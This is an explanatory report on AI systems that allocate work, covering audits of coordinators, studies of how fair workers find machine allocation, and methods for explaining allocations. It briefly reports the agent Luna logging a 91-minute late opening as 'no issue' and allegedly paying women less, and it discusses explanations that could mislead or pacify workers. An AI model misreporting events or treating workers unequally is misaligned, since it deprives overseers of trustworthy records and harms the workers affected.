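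A coordinator's own log can also be misleading. In July, an employee warned Luna of a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna recorded this as "no issue", according to News Anyway. The time of the first sale or a record from the door would be better evidence, because Luna would not have written either.

To address Ana's question about Ben, an employer could give a staff representative a sealed copy of the cost table before each allocation. If the coordinator later claims that tasks 1 and 2 would give Ben a load of 9, the representative can check the claim against the copy without showing Ana his figures. This would expose numbers invented after she complained, but the representative would also need to compare Ben's figures with how long the tasks took him, in case the table favoured him from the start.

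Companies that run coordinators can monitor them closely. Andon Labs has a system that compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts staff if it breaks the rules. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, the founders speak of "monitoring every interaction". But Andon Labs still chooses what to disclose, and much of what the public knows about Luna's hiring and management comes from the company.

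An outside audit does not rely on the company's account. Binns and colleagues audited Uber by using drivers' legal right to copies of their personal data. Worker Info Exchange requested the data on the drivers' behalf, and a typical response contained 40 to 45 files from different parts of Uber's systems. The researchers removed names, combined the records and worked with drivers to decide what to measure. The combined records showed that pay had become less predictable across the group, which no single driver could have shown.

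The records still came from Uber, and they showed the results of its software but not the code or objective behind them. An auditor with access to the coordinator itself could learn more by changing one fact and rerunning the decision. Andon Labs did something similar when it replayed the dismissal scenario on seven AI models, although it was testing its own experiment.

Such access would also help resolve a disputed claim about the shop. SUCCESS reports, without giving a source, that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour lower than a man's it hired for the shop. Payroll records could show whether the gap existed. To find out whether sex caused it, an auditor would need to repeat Luna's pay decisions with the applicants' sexes switched and their experience and duties unchanged.

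## When people see an allocation as fair

A worker can believe the coordinator is accurate and honest and still think it has treated her unfairly. Researchers have mostly studied such judgements by comparing machines with human managers, and their results conflict. Warehouse workers in China thought a machine shared out work more fairly than a person did, yet many people who imagine having a machine as their manager expect it to be less fair.

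### The Alibaba warehouse experiment

*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a 2019 experiment that compared two ways of assigning pick lists in an Alibaba warehouse. For 15 days, half of the workers scanned a bar code and received their lists from a machine that apparently used an algorithm. The other half got theirs from a human distributor, who secretly followed the same algorithm. Both groups then worked through their lists in the same way on a handheld device. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* adds that the 50 pickers earned an hourly wage and that a typical list had about 20 items.

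Workers who received their lists from an algorithm rated the process as fairer than workers who received them from a person, by 0.94 to 1.02 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, this gap puts the average worker in the algorithm group above about 83 to 85 percent of the other group. The algorithm group also picked 17.86 percent more items in the same time, or 15.56 percent more after the researchers adjusted for the time of day, the workload and workers' demographics.

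Both groups' lists were equally difficult, so better work cannot explain the machine's higher ratings. The groups differed only in who or what appeared to assign the lists, and in whatever accompanied that, such as scanning a code instead of dealing with a distributor. In the Peruvian experiment, by contrast, replacing the managers also changed which analyst handled which case. Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* reports that the warehouse algorithm assigned lists at random and that Bai attributes the result to procedural fairness. Pickers worry that a manager will save the light lists for friends, but they apparently did not expect this of a machine.

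It is less clear whether the machine gained workers' confidence or the human distributor lost it. According to UCLA Anderson Review, pickers had previously taken printed lists from a pile on a table. If so, the experiment gave the distributor a new opportunity to play favourites, and some of the gap may reflect suspicion of that person. According to Olin Blog (2021), however, people had handed out the lists before Alibaba began to automate the process. A third group that kept the old system would have helped settle the question.

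Bai and colleagues found similar results in a second field experiment with different warehouse workers. In online experiments, Americans also rated algorithmic assignment as fairer, although they only imagined being pickers. In the first warehouse, the gain in efficiency was larger among workers who cared more about fairness and about how difficult their lists were. This supports the idea that people worked faster because they felt fairly treated, but it is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because the researchers could randomise who appeared to assign the work but not how fair it felt.

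The sample was also small. All 4,486 pick lists and 108 daily questionnaires came from the same 50 people, about 90 lists and two questionnaires each. The effects lasted beyond the first day, so they were not just a reaction to something new, but two weeks of data cannot show what workers would think after a year.

The experiment also did not test a bad allocation. Random assignment evens out over time. If a quarter of all lists are heavy, a picker would usually get between 14 and 31 heavy ones out of 90, which could look like favouritism. Out of 1,500, about a year's work at the same pace, the usual range would be 340 to 410. A coordinator that sent the heavy lists to whoever had lifted them fastest in the past would keep giving the same pickers more than their share, and workers might then stop seeing the machine as impartial.

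### When machines seem unfair or disrespectful

Lee (2018) asked people to read about a managerial decision and told them that either a human or an algorithm had made it. Participants thought the algorithm was as fair as the human at assigning work and setting schedules, but less fair at hiring and evaluating people. The findings on assignment and scheduling are the relevant ones for a coordinator, and they show no disadvantage in perceived fairness, although researchers often cite the study as evidence against machine managers.

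Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) found that people considered algorithmic personnel decisions less fair because they thought algorithms could not take qualitative information and context into account. Suppose a nurse often stays late to sit with frightened patients, but the hospital's software records only that she works slowly. She objects to the measure itself, so showing her that it is applied to every nurse in the same way would not answer her complaint.

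Lee and Baykal (2017) studied algorithms that divide things among people and come with mathematical proofs of fairness. In their first study, 30 percent of participants thought the result was less than fair to themselves, and 36 percent thought it less than fair to the group. Participants objected that the algorithms did not allow for different ideas of fairness or for how people behave towards one another. They also made mistakes when expressing their preferences as numbers. In a second experiment, people rated the algorithms' decisions as less fair than decisions a group reached by discussion, though this depended on each person's power within the group and knowledge of programming.

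These objections apply to most methods of dividing tasks between Ana and Ben. Ana might happily take the heaviest task this week because Ben covered for her while she was ill. Even if an algorithm proved that her load exceeds her maximin share, both would consider the proof irrelevant.

People may also find it demeaning to have a machine as a manager. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes five preregistered studies, some with a live manager based on the language model GPT-3, in which people reported lower status and more negative emotions under algorithmic management, which they took as a sign that their work was not complex. GPT-3 is now very old, but a better model might not remove this concern, because it is about what the arrangement implies about the job. A picker could consider the software impartial and still feel that her employer did not think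 she was worth a supervisor's time.

Knowing that a machine is involved can also lower productivity. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (2021) reports a field experiment at a company that used AI to give employees feedback on their performance. The AI's analysis improved the feedback and made employees more productive, but telling them that the feedback came from an AI reduced their productivity. The two experiments may differ because feedback is a judgement of a person's work and a random pick list is not.

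### Paid work under human and AI managers

For *Toward human-centered AI management*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) hired 504 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to take a personality test. They told some that an algorithm would judge whether they had taken the test seriously, and others that a researcher would. A positive verdict earned a $1.30 bonus. The next day, 363 of the workers returned to hear the verdict. The researchers had deliberately made it wrong for about half of them.

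The type of manager made no significant difference to how fair workers thought the procedure or the result was, how seriously they took the test, or how willing they were to do similar work again. The verdict had a strong effect on perceived fairness. It affected the ratings of conscientious workers, who lost a bonus they had earned if the verdict was unfavourable, and also those of careless workers, for whom the favourable verdict was the wrong one. People were therefore not judging fairness by the verdict's accuracy alone. Among the careless workers, the difference between the two managers came close to statistical significance, so it is less certain that the type of manager made no difference to them.

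In Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, 382 people worked in the video game Minecraft. They had three ten-minute rounds to make an iron pickaxe. After each round, a manager rated them as beginner, intermediate or advanced, and they earned 0, 20 or 50 cents accordingly. The manager was a skilled human player, a human who received an AI's recommendations, or one of two AI systems. The first AI followed evaluation principles that people had defined. The second used a decision tree, which classifies players through a series of branching questions, and was trained on crowdworkers' assessments of gameplay videos.

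| Source of the rating | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Average pay per round | Perceived fairness compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human manager | 23% | 32% | 46% | 29 cents | – |
| Human with AI recommendations | 17% | 52% | 31% | 26 cents | No significant difference |
| Rule-based AI | 11% | 88% | 1% | 18 cents | No significant difference |
| Decision-tree AI | 47% | 52% | 1% | 11 cents | Lower |
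| Workers' own assessment | 8% | 61% | 31% | 28 cents, if managers had agreed | – |

The rule-based AI paid about 40 percent less than human managers, yet workers did not rate it less fair or lose motivation. Dong and colleagues warn that an AI's apparent impartiality could enable "silent exploitation". Workers whose human managers rated them higher than they had rated themselves scored fairness 1.30 higher than workers whose managers rated them lower. Under the rule-based AI, the difference was only about 0.61. Workers may take a low rating from a machine less personally because they do not suspect it of disrespect.

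The distribution of ratings may also explain part of the result. The rule-based AI gave nearly everyone the middle rating, which most workers had also given themselves. It left 11 percent of attempts unpaid, compared with 23 percent under human managers, and the researchers found no clear evidence that it rated workers below their own assessment more often than human managers did. Much of the saving on pay therefore came from withholding high ratings, which many workers had not expected. The decision-tree AI left 47 percent of attempts unpaid, and perceived fairness and motivation fell under that system.

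### Unequal shares within a team

When a coordinator divides a fixed amount of work, one worker's loss benefits a colleague, which was not the case in the Minecraft and crowdwork experiments. *Robot Assisted Tower Construction* (Jung, DiFranzo and colleagues, 2018) describes a task designed to study this kind of situation, in which a robot hands out building blocks to a group. Later experiments by some of the same researchers used a cooperative version of Tetris, in which an allocator decides which of two teammates controls each falling block. People want turns in a game, so these experiments are closer to sharing out desirable work than chores.

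*Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (2019) tested an allocator that starts without knowing who plays well. It has to give each player enough turns to find out, but every turn it gives to the weaker player may cost the team points. A common way to manage this trade-off is to calculate a score for each player and give the next turn to whoever has the higher one:

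score = success rate so far + √(2 ln *t* / *n*)

Here *t* is the number of blocks so far, and *n* is the number that the player has received. The second term is larger for players who have received few blocks, because the allocator has less data on them. Suppose that after 20 blocks, one player has placed 9 of 12 well and the other 4 of 8. Their scores are 0.75 + 0.71 = 1.46 and 0.50 + 0.87 = 1.37, so the stronger player gets the next block.

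The researchers added a minimum share of turns for each player and compared minimums of 25, 33 and 50 percent. In the example, the weaker player has had 40 percent of the blocks, so only the 50 percent minimum would give them the next one. *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* (2024), an overview of this work, reports 290 participants. Fairer distribution led to more trust in the allocator, and the team's performance did not decline.

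Strong and weak players disagreed significantly about whether the allocation was fair only when the minimum share of turns was 25 percent. With a minimum of 33 percent, the players had nearly the same number of turns in practice, so they had little to disagree about, and the result does not show that people will accept a two-to-one split.

Claure, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior*, studied how an allocation affects the way teammates see each other. They varied whether a player received fewer blocks than their partner, the same number or more, and whether the allocator appeared to be a human or an AI. Players who received more blocks saw their partner as less dominant when they thought an AI, rather than a human, had made the decision. In AIhub's *Tetris reveals how people respond to an unfair AI algorithm* (2023), Jung says that most research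 on algorithmic fairness had concentrated on the decision or the algorithm and neglected relationships between the people affected.

Bowyer reports in *AI in Tetris Game Alters Player Perception and Performance* that equal turns also led to lower scores on average than unequal turns in this experiment. Claure's explanation is that a strong player who gets most of the blocks raises the team's score and also improves with practice. No such drop appeared in the 2019 experiment, perhaps because its minimum shares prevented the most lopsided splits. In a workplace, if a coordinator keeps giving difficult cases to the clerk who is best at them, the other clerks don't get the practice they need to improve, and their records will then seem to justify the allocation.

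Machine management may affect relationships between workers even when everyone gets an equal share. In five preregistered studies, Fuchs and his co-authors found that people with an algorithmic manager were less inclined to help other workers because they saw others more as objects. In one experiment, people wrote marketing slogans and could then advise others on the task. Those with an algorithmic manager offered about 20 percent less advice, although their own slogans were about as good. A survey of logistics workers suggested that regular contact with colleagues protects against this effect. A warehouse that replaces its distributor with a bar code might therefore be rated fairer but lose some of the help that pickers give each other.

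### Why the findings differ

#### The type of task

Lee's 2018 experiment is good evidence that the type of task matters, because it found both results with the same method. The warehouse experiment fits this pattern, since dividing similar pick lists requires little insight into people. The crowdwork experiment does not fit, because workers thought the algorithm was as fair as a researcher, even though judging whether someone has taken a personality test seriously seems to require human understanding.

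What people see as fair also depends on the kind of work. Pickers may want the same treatment as everyone else, while UCLA Anderson Review notes that people in other jobs want recognition for their individual contributions. A senior analyst who has always received the hardest files might feel insulted by a random share of easy ones, even if her colleagues welcomed the change.

#### The human alternative

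Whether a machine seems fair also depends on what people compare it with. The pickers compared it with a distributor who might have had favourites, while Lee and Baykal compared algorithms with a discussion in which people could speak for themselves. These comparisons could easily give opposite results even if people had the same opinion of algorithms in both. *Lessons from Regulating Automated Management*, published by Tech Policy Press, describes workers who preferred automated management to their previous jobs under human managers. One attraction was that they spent less effort guessing what the manager wanted when the employer explained the system clearly.

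*Reducing perceptions of discrimination*, the plan for an online experiment due to begin in late 2022, describes a better way to test this. Workers do an easier, lower-paid proofreading job after being passed over for a harder, better-paid one. The assigner is a manager who knows their race and gender, a manager who doesn't, or an algorithm that uses only their education and test scores. If workers object to possible discrimination, the manager who doesn't know their race and gender should seem fairer than the one who does. Any remaining difference between that manager and the algorithm would reflect what people think of algorithms themselves.

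The plan also includes figures from a pilot study in which people only read about the scenario. About 10 percent of white, non-Hispanic men perceived discrimination by the manager who knew workers' demographics, compared with 45 percent of Black men and 70 percent of Black women. People who expect a human manager to discriminate have more to gain from an impartial machine. An experiment's average result could therefore depend heavily on who takes part.

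#### Favourable outcomes

People tend to think a decision is fairer when it benefits them. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, found that this effect could outweigh the effect of learning that an algorithm was strongly biased against particular groups.

Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026) found the same tendency in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*. In their first experiment, 1,157 people worked together online to identify a robber in a visual puzzle. An AI manager then supposedly chose the best player, who received an extra £0.50. The choice was random, but winners still rated the manager as fairer, more competent and more trustworthy than losers did. Describing the manager as female, male or neither made no significant difference. Describing it as highly competent raised fairness ratings among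 losers but not among winners.

The outcome affected fairness ratings more than anything else the researchers varied, but it accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation that the other factors didn't explain. In a second experiment, the AI managers had faces, and people rated feminine-looking ones as more competent and trustworthy than masculine-looking ones, mainly when the outcome was favourable. The two experiments included 2,505 people in total. Neither compared AI managers with human ones, so they cannot show whether people are more self-interested when judging machines than when judging humans.

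*The Effect of Algorithmic Management on Work Performance* (2023) plans an experiment with Mechanical Turk workers that would directly compare assignments made by algorithms and by people. It would exclude workers who prefer the less desirable task. Each of the others would get either the well-paid task they want or a poorly paid one they don't want, and would learn whether an algorithm or a member of the personnel team assigned it. The researchers predicted that workers would put less effort into a bad assignment if it came from an algorithm, but that their satisfaction would fall further if it came from a human. If they are right, a machine coordinator could receive few complaints about bad allocations and still get worse work.

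*Fairness in Algorithmic Management* (Jabagi, Croteau and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 435 Uber drivers. Drivers who thought the algorithms were fair tended to feel that the company supported them, and the fairness of outcomes was particularly important. The survey cannot show whether one view led to the other, since drivers who earn well may rate both more favourably.

Favourable outcomes cannot explain the warehouse result, because both groups had equally difficult lists. But outcomes can make it harder for an employer to find out whether its coordinator is fair. If Ana's load falls from 6 to 5 and Ben's rises from 5 to 7, she will probably rate the coordinator as fairer and he will probably rate it as less fair, so the employer will learn little about the rule from their average rating. The employer would get a better measure of procedural fairness by asking both of them before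 they see their tasks.

#### Imagined and experienced allocation

Dong and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that people who only imagine an AI manager are likely to be too negative, because people are poor at predicting how they will adapt to change and most of what they have read about AI managers is critical. In their survey of 488 UK citizens, 66 percent disapproved of replacing human managers with AI, about twice as many as disapproved of AI assistants or coworkers. They also cite studies of job interviews in which people expected an AI interviewer to be less fair than a human one but rated the two about equally after a simulated interview.

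Research on workers who already have a machine manager can instead overstate their satisfaction. Some who disliked the arrangement may have left, and those who remain may exaggerate their satisfaction if they think their employer will read the answers. The warehouse experiment avoided the first problem by assigning workers to the two groups at random, but it may not have avoided the second, because its pickers were answering questions about how their own workplace allocated work.

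But experience does not explain the whole conflict. The Americans who only imagined being pickers favoured the algorithm, just as the real pickers did, while Lee and Baykal's participants had entered their own preferences into the fair-division software and many still disliked the result. The experiments were also too short to show how people react to unfairness that builds up over years, such as working three Christmases in a row while a colleague works none. The Minecraft players worked for about 40 minutes and the pickers for 15 days.

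## How the coordinator answers a challenge

A worker who thinks she has the wrong tasks can ask why the coordinator did not choose a particular alternative. Such a challenge always compares the allocation with an alternative, but people often leave the alternative unstated. If Ana asks why she has task 1, she may mean "Why me and not Ben?" or "Why this task and not task 2?", and the two questions have different answers. A contrastive explanation shows why the coordinator chose its allocation over the alternative she had in mind.

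When Ana has tasks 1 and 3, she may ask why Ben can't do task 1 in addition to task 2. If the coordinator answers that Ben's load would then be 9, it is giving a contrastive explanation. If Ana knew only that the coordinator keeps the heavier load as low as possible, she would not know why her own idea fails.

A counterfactual explanation tells a person which input would have given them the result they wanted. For example, Ana would have received tasks 1 and 2 if she had reported a load above 5 for task 3. The explanation is accurate, but it also shows her how to get a lighter list next time by exaggerating.

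The coordinator has to turn a question into a constraint before it can answer. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2026) uses two kinds of constraint, requirements and bans. If Ana asks "Why doesn't Ben have task 1?", her question becomes a requirement that Ben do task 1. If she asks "Why do I have task 3?", it becomes a ban on giving her task 3. "Why do I have task 1 instead of task 2?" needs both a requirement and a ban.

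### Replaying the negotiation

The AI Task Allocator answers a challenge by replaying the simulated negotiation that produced its allocation. In the example that Zahedi and colleagues give, two people divide five tasks. Person 0 gets tasks 1, 3 and 4, and person 1 gets tasks 2 and 5. Person 1 thinks that task 5 takes about as much effort as the other four together, and asks to do only that. The coordinator makes this request the opening offer and works out what would follow, using everyone's true costs:

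1. Person 1 offers to do only task 5, and someone rejects the offer.
2. The coordinator offers to give person 1 tasks 4 and 5, and someone rejects this too.
3. Person 0 offers to give person 1 tasks 2, 4 and 5, and everyone accepts.

Person 1 would end up with both of the original tasks and task 4 as well, so the request would backfire.

This shows person 1 how the bargaining would go, but not whether it would be reasonable for them to do only task 5. The replay also leaves out the original allocation, so the negotiation cannot return to it. Turn order and the penalty for delay can decide who gets the work, so person 1 could fairly object that they never agreed to bargain under these rules.

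Zahedi and colleagues sketch a proof that the coordinator can always refute a challenge in this way, but that can be true in general only if delay is penalized. When the simulated negotiation gave Ana all three tasks, every other allocation would have given her less work, so the coordinator could have used a replay to refute her objection only by adding a penalty for the delay.

#### What participants thought of the replay

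In the first of two studies, 38 students played the sous-chef for a restaurant meal with three tasks and the senior student on a class project with five. In each scenario, they chose between the coordinator's allocation and two or three alternatives that each reassigned one task. In the second study, 40 graduate students did the same for a research paper with three tasks.

| What participants chose | Restaurant meal | Class project | Research paper |
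|---|---|---|---|
| The coordinator's allocation, as fair | 84.2% | 86.4% | 55% |
| The alternative the model predicted | 15.8% | 7.9% | 37.5% |
| Another alternative | 0% | 5.3% | 7.5% |

In every scenario, most people accepted the allocation, though the majority was narrow in the paper scenario. Those who objected mostly chose the alternative the model had predicted, which suggests that the model partly captures how people look for a better deal.

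Only the objectors rated the explanations. In the first study, they compared the replay with an empty explanation and an exhaustive one. The empty explanation was only a statement that teammates would not accept the alternative allocation and that this allocation would not ensure good performance. The exhaustive one listed teammates' costs and the team's performance for every allocation. Ratings ran from 1 to 5.

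| Explanation | Cooking: understandable | Cooking: convincing | Class project: understandable | Class project: convincing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 4.5 | 2.33 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Exhaustive | 4.3 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Replayed negotiation | 4.5 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

Judging by the percentages, these averages appear to come from six people for cooking and five for the class project. The three explanations differed significantly in how convincing they were, but not in how understandable they were. The replay ranked as the most convincing and the empty explanation as the least. In the class project, the replay was also the hardest to understand. With so few raters this could be chance, but it could also mean that an argument can persuade people who have not followed it closely.

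In the paper-writing study, the objectors saw only the replay and found it understandable and moderately convincing. Zahedi and colleagues suspect that people who see only one explanation imagine that a better one exists.

#### When people ask, and how long the answer is

In simulations, Zahedi and colleagues varied how wrong people were about their teammates' costs. Replays became longer only when people underestimated those costs. The researchers had expected larger errors to lengthen replays, but random errors did not.

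Ana's case shows why. If she underestimates how hard Ben finds the tasks, she thinks moving one to him would do no harm, and the coordinator has to correct her. If she thinks each task is twice as hard for him as it is, she expects task 1 to raise his load to 18 and doesn't ask. She would then keep quiet even if the coordinator had made a mistake that disadvantaged her. An employer who receives few challenges therefore cannot conclude that the allocations are good, since workers may overestimate how hard their colleagues find the tasks.

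With two people and five projects, the longest replay had eight steps out of a possible 31. Replays could be much longer in larger teams. In a simulation with four people and four tasks, replays became shorter as a person learned the costs of more colleagues. But even for someone who knew every colleague's costs, they averaged roughly 25 offers, about a tenth of the longest possible replay. Few workers would read that many offers at the start of a shift.

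### Enforcing the request and showing who would lose

Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, take a more direct approach that involves no bargaining. Their method, CMAoE, adds the person's request to the original problem as a constraint, solves the problem again and compares the two solutions. To keep the comparison short, it also penalises changes. For a coordinator that minimises a cost *f*, the new problem is to minimise

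*α f*(*x′*) + *β* Σ |*x′<sub>k</sub>* − *x<sub>k</sub>*|

Here *x* is the original allocation and *x′* is the new one. Each is a list of ones and zeros showing whether each person does each task, so the sum counts the differences between the two allocations. A large *α* gives priority to the quality of the new allocation, while a large *β* keeps it as close as possible to the original.

Suppose Ana asks why she has to do task 1. The coordinator now has to give that task to Ben.

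| Allocation | Ana's tasks | Ben's tasks | Ana's load | Ben's load | Heavier load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 3 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Request enforced, quality first | 2, 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Request enforced, fewest changes | 3 | 1, 2 | 4 | 9 | 9 |

If the coordinator puts quality first, it answers that Ana would have to take task 2 in exchange and would be worse off. If it puts making the fewest changes first, it answers that Ben's load would rise to 9. Both answers are correct, but the first appeals to Ana's own interest and the second to her sympathy for Ben. The employer chooses between them by setting two numbers that Ana never sees.

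Zehtabi and colleagues compared the two settings on 100 questions in each of four kinds of problem and concluded that the choice of setting usually makes little difference. Task allocation is an exception, because the settings gave solutions of the same quality and explanations of the same length for only 30 of its 100 questions.

CMAoE can present the comparison in two ways. A short explanation gives only the overall loss, such as a rise in the heavier load from 6 to 7. A full explanation lists each change, the person it affects and how much it matters.

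#### Satisfaction and the wish to complain

To test these explanations, Zehtabi and colleagues gave 207 computer science students deliberately unfavourable solutions to problems such as sharing out tasks or seating wedding guests. The students rated their satisfaction and their wish to complain on five-point scales, then saw an explanation and rated them again. Some saw a short or full explanation, and others saw only "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated". The researchers included the apology because people sometimes respond to any explanation, whatever it contains. These are the averages for task allocation:

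| Explanation | Participants | Satisfaction with the allocation | Wish to complain | Satisfaction with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 84 | 1.79 | 3.82 | – |
| "Sorry" | 30 | 1.63 | 4.00 | 1.97 |
| Short | 27 | 2.70 | 2.67 | 2.92 |
| Full | 27 | 2.59 | 2.89 | 3.00 |

Both real explanations made people less inclined to complain, but the apology did not. Satisfaction with the allocation rose but, unsurprisingly, stayed below the middle of the scale, because the participants still had the same bad tasks. In the other three problems, the full explanation reduced the wish to complain the most, followed by the short one and then the apology. People liked the full explanation significantly more than the short one for wedding seating and vehicle routing. For task allocation they liked the two almost equally, perhaps because the problem was simpler.

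In a second study, 40 computer science students and graduates saw either a contrastive explanation from CMAoE or a counterfactual one from an earlier method. In a problem about sharing storage space, people who saw the contrastive explanation were less inclined to complain (3.05 against 3.81). For wedding seating, the scores were almost identical (2.59 and 2.60). The study did not compare the two methods on task allocation because the earlier one could not handle it.

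### Giving reasons for an unmet preference

Workers often just want to know why they did not get the day they asked for. In *Explaining Preference-driven Schedules*, Pozanco, Mosca and colleagues (2022) describe EXPRES, a system that answers this question by citing the co-workers' preferences that took priority. They developed it at the bank J.P. Morgan to allocate a limited number of desks when staff returned to the office during the Covid pandemic, but a hospital could use the same method for shifts.

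The bank ranked four types of preference, from most to least important: a minimum number of days in the office, meetings, days with a working group and preferred weekdays. If someone does not get a day they asked for, EXPRES looks at every desk in use that day. For each desk, it finds a satisfied preference that explains why the person sitting there was given a place and that ranks at least as high as the unmet one. If several qualify, it picks the most important.

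In the worked example, eight employees share five desks, and Edith wants to know why she cannot come in on Thursday. The answer is that George, Bob and Charlie need their minimum number of days, Alice has a meeting and Fei is with a working group. These reasons all rank above Edith's preference for a weekday.

The answer is less conclusive when a colleague's preference has the same rank as the one it overrode. Pozanco and colleagues acknowledge that this suggests another schedule, equally good by the bank's rules, would have met the person's preference. EXPRES also needs to cite satisfied preferences, and in simulations with ten employees it could not explain about 35 percent of the unmet requests for a minimum number of days.

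For unmet weekday preferences, EXPRES could produce an average of 44.5 different explanations, which gives an employer many to choose from. If Alice's meeting is confidential, for example, EXPRES can cite her working group instead. The statement about her group is true, but the group may not be why she got the desk, so the explanation could be misleading, and misleading reasons make a coordinator hard to trust.

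#### Comparing EXPRES with human explanations

Ten people who had made schedules with the bank's scheduling tool wrote explanations for two fictitious cases. They took about three minutes over each, while EXPRES took less than a second. The researchers then showed 28 employees six explanations for each case, three from EXPRES and three from people, and asked them to choose the three most satisfying. Explanations from EXPRES received 55 of the 84 choices in the first case and 51 in the second. The researchers had picked the human explanations for variety rather than quality, so better ones might have been chosen more often.

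The most popular human explanation was also the vaguest. In Edith's case, 17 of the 28 employees chose the explanation that too many people had asked for Thursday. This is true, since six people had asked for Thursday and there were five desks, but it does not explain who got the desks. Two went to George and Charlie, neither of whom had listed Thursday. Each had asked for at least four days that week and was away on one day, so he had to come in on all the others. The employees who judged the explanations saw only Edith's preferences and schedule, so they could not have noticed this.

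Pozanco and colleagues left open whether explanations make people more satisfied with the schedule itself.

### What an answer reveals about colleagues

The answer to a challenge about one person's work is usually about someone else's. If Ana knows that Ben has a load of 5 for task 2, and the coordinator tells her that adding task 1 would raise it to 9, she can work out that task 1 adds 4. If she then asks about task 3 and learns that adding it to task 2 instead would raise his load to 12, she knows that it adds 7, and two questions have told her how much each of Ben's possible tasks adds to his load. If one of those figures is high because of an illness, she may guess that too.

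In a team of two, leaving out Ben's name would not hide his load from Ana. A short explanation might not hide it either. If the coordinator tells Ana only that moving task 1 would raise the heavier load to 9, she can work out that the 9 is Ben's, because she knows her own load would be 4.

*AI for Explaining Decisions in Multi-Agent Environments* (2019) illustrates the privacy problem with a school that assigns teachers to classes. Alice gets a timetable she didn't want, for a reason that involves her colleague Bob. The paper asks whether the system should still give her this reason if both are new to the school and don't know each other. Zehtabi and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which people preferred explanations that contained only information everyone already had, but they leave privacy in CMAoE to future work.

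EXPRES can remove names, so Edith would learn only that three colleagues needed their minimum number of days, one had a meeting and one was with a working group. In an office of eight, she could probably work out the names by seeing who was at the desks.

Sometimes a system can explain a decision without exposing anyone. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (2025) analyses a simple auction in formal logic. A losing bidder who sees all the bids can tell why they lost but also who bid against them, while hiding every bid protects the rivals' privacy but tells the loser nothing. The solution is to announce that a first bid has arrived without naming the bidder, so that the loser can identify what caused the loss but not who. A coordinator could similarly tell a nurse that someone with a prior claim had taken the last free Saturday, as long as several colleagues could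 have made that claim. But withholding details about the claim also makes it harder for her to check that it exists.

### Whether explanations inform people or pacify them

These user studies measured whether people liked an explanation, found it convincing or still wanted to complain, but not whether they could tell a sound allocation from a bad one. A fall in the average wish to complain from 3.82 to 2.67 is an improvement if the complaints were groundless, but a serious problem if they were justified. The participants never received a flawed allocation with an explanation that defended it, so the results cannot show whether they would have noticed the flaw despite the explanation.

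How much people like an explanation is a poor measure of how well it works. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), about programs that plan using explicit beliefs and goals, warns that people may prefer explanations that are less effective at supporting appropriate trust. It also cites a study of self-driving cars in which contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding compared with ordinary "why" explanations, but did help people judge who was accountable for a collision or near miss. *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025) asked people which of two explanations of a meeting schedule was easier to understand and which they would pass on to others, but a false explanation could do well on both questions.

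One reply is that people were responding to the content of the real explanations, because the apology in Zehtabi and colleagues' study reduced the wish to complain by less than the explanations did, or not at all. That result shows that not just any polite message would have worked as well, but it does not show that people assessed the content, because invented figures would have looked just as relevant.

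A stronger reply is that the solver derives the explanation from the same problem as the allocation, so people who believe it believe something true, as long as the table of task loads is right. Suppose Ana has hurt her back, so task 3 is now a load of 8 for her, but the coordinator still has the old figure of 4. She asks why Ben can't do it. According to the coordinator's table, the best allocation with Ben doing task 3 gives Ana tasks 1 and 2 and raises the heavier of their two loads from 6 to 7. The change would actually lower the heavier load from 10 to 7.

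If Ana sees only the totals, she drops a justified complaint because the calculation is correct. If she sees the full explanation, which lists task 3 as a load of 4 for her, she can spot the mistake. Including a worker's own figures therefore lets her check them without revealing anything about her colleagues. For task allocation, however, the short explanation reduced the wish to complain at least as much as the full one, which did better in the other three problems. An employer who looked only at complaints about tasks might therefore see no reason to prefer the full explanation, though it is more useful.

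#### A test with flawed schedules

*Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation* (Leigh, Letsios and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing whether explanations help people find mistakes. The researchers gave 28 employees of the Italian software company Terranova schedules that were inefficient or impossible to carry out, and asked for better ones. In one schedule, a worker had one job while a colleague had three, and the solution was to move one job across. Participants did half of the questions by hand and half with a tool that checked a schedule, explained its faults and suggested changes. For example, the tool looked for jobs that workers could pass on or swap to reduce the longest time any of them spent working and travelling.

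Participants answered 54 percent of questions correctly by hand and 74 percent with the tool, and their median time per question fell from 368 seconds to 71. These are large gains on realistic work, but the tool also drew diagrams and did the arithmetic, so the explanations may account for only part of them. The researchers also used the tool's own checks to decide whether a schedule was correct, which could have favoured people who followed its suggestions.

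On one question, the tool recommended a schedule that was not the best available, and every respondent gave an answer that was optimal by the tool's standards. On another, the tool kept suggesting that people move a job when the problem was that two workers each held a piece of equipment the job needed. Only 29 percent found a correct schedule, the lowest rate in the study. Explanations helped people correct faults the tool could detect, but left them ill-prepared when the tool itself was wrong.

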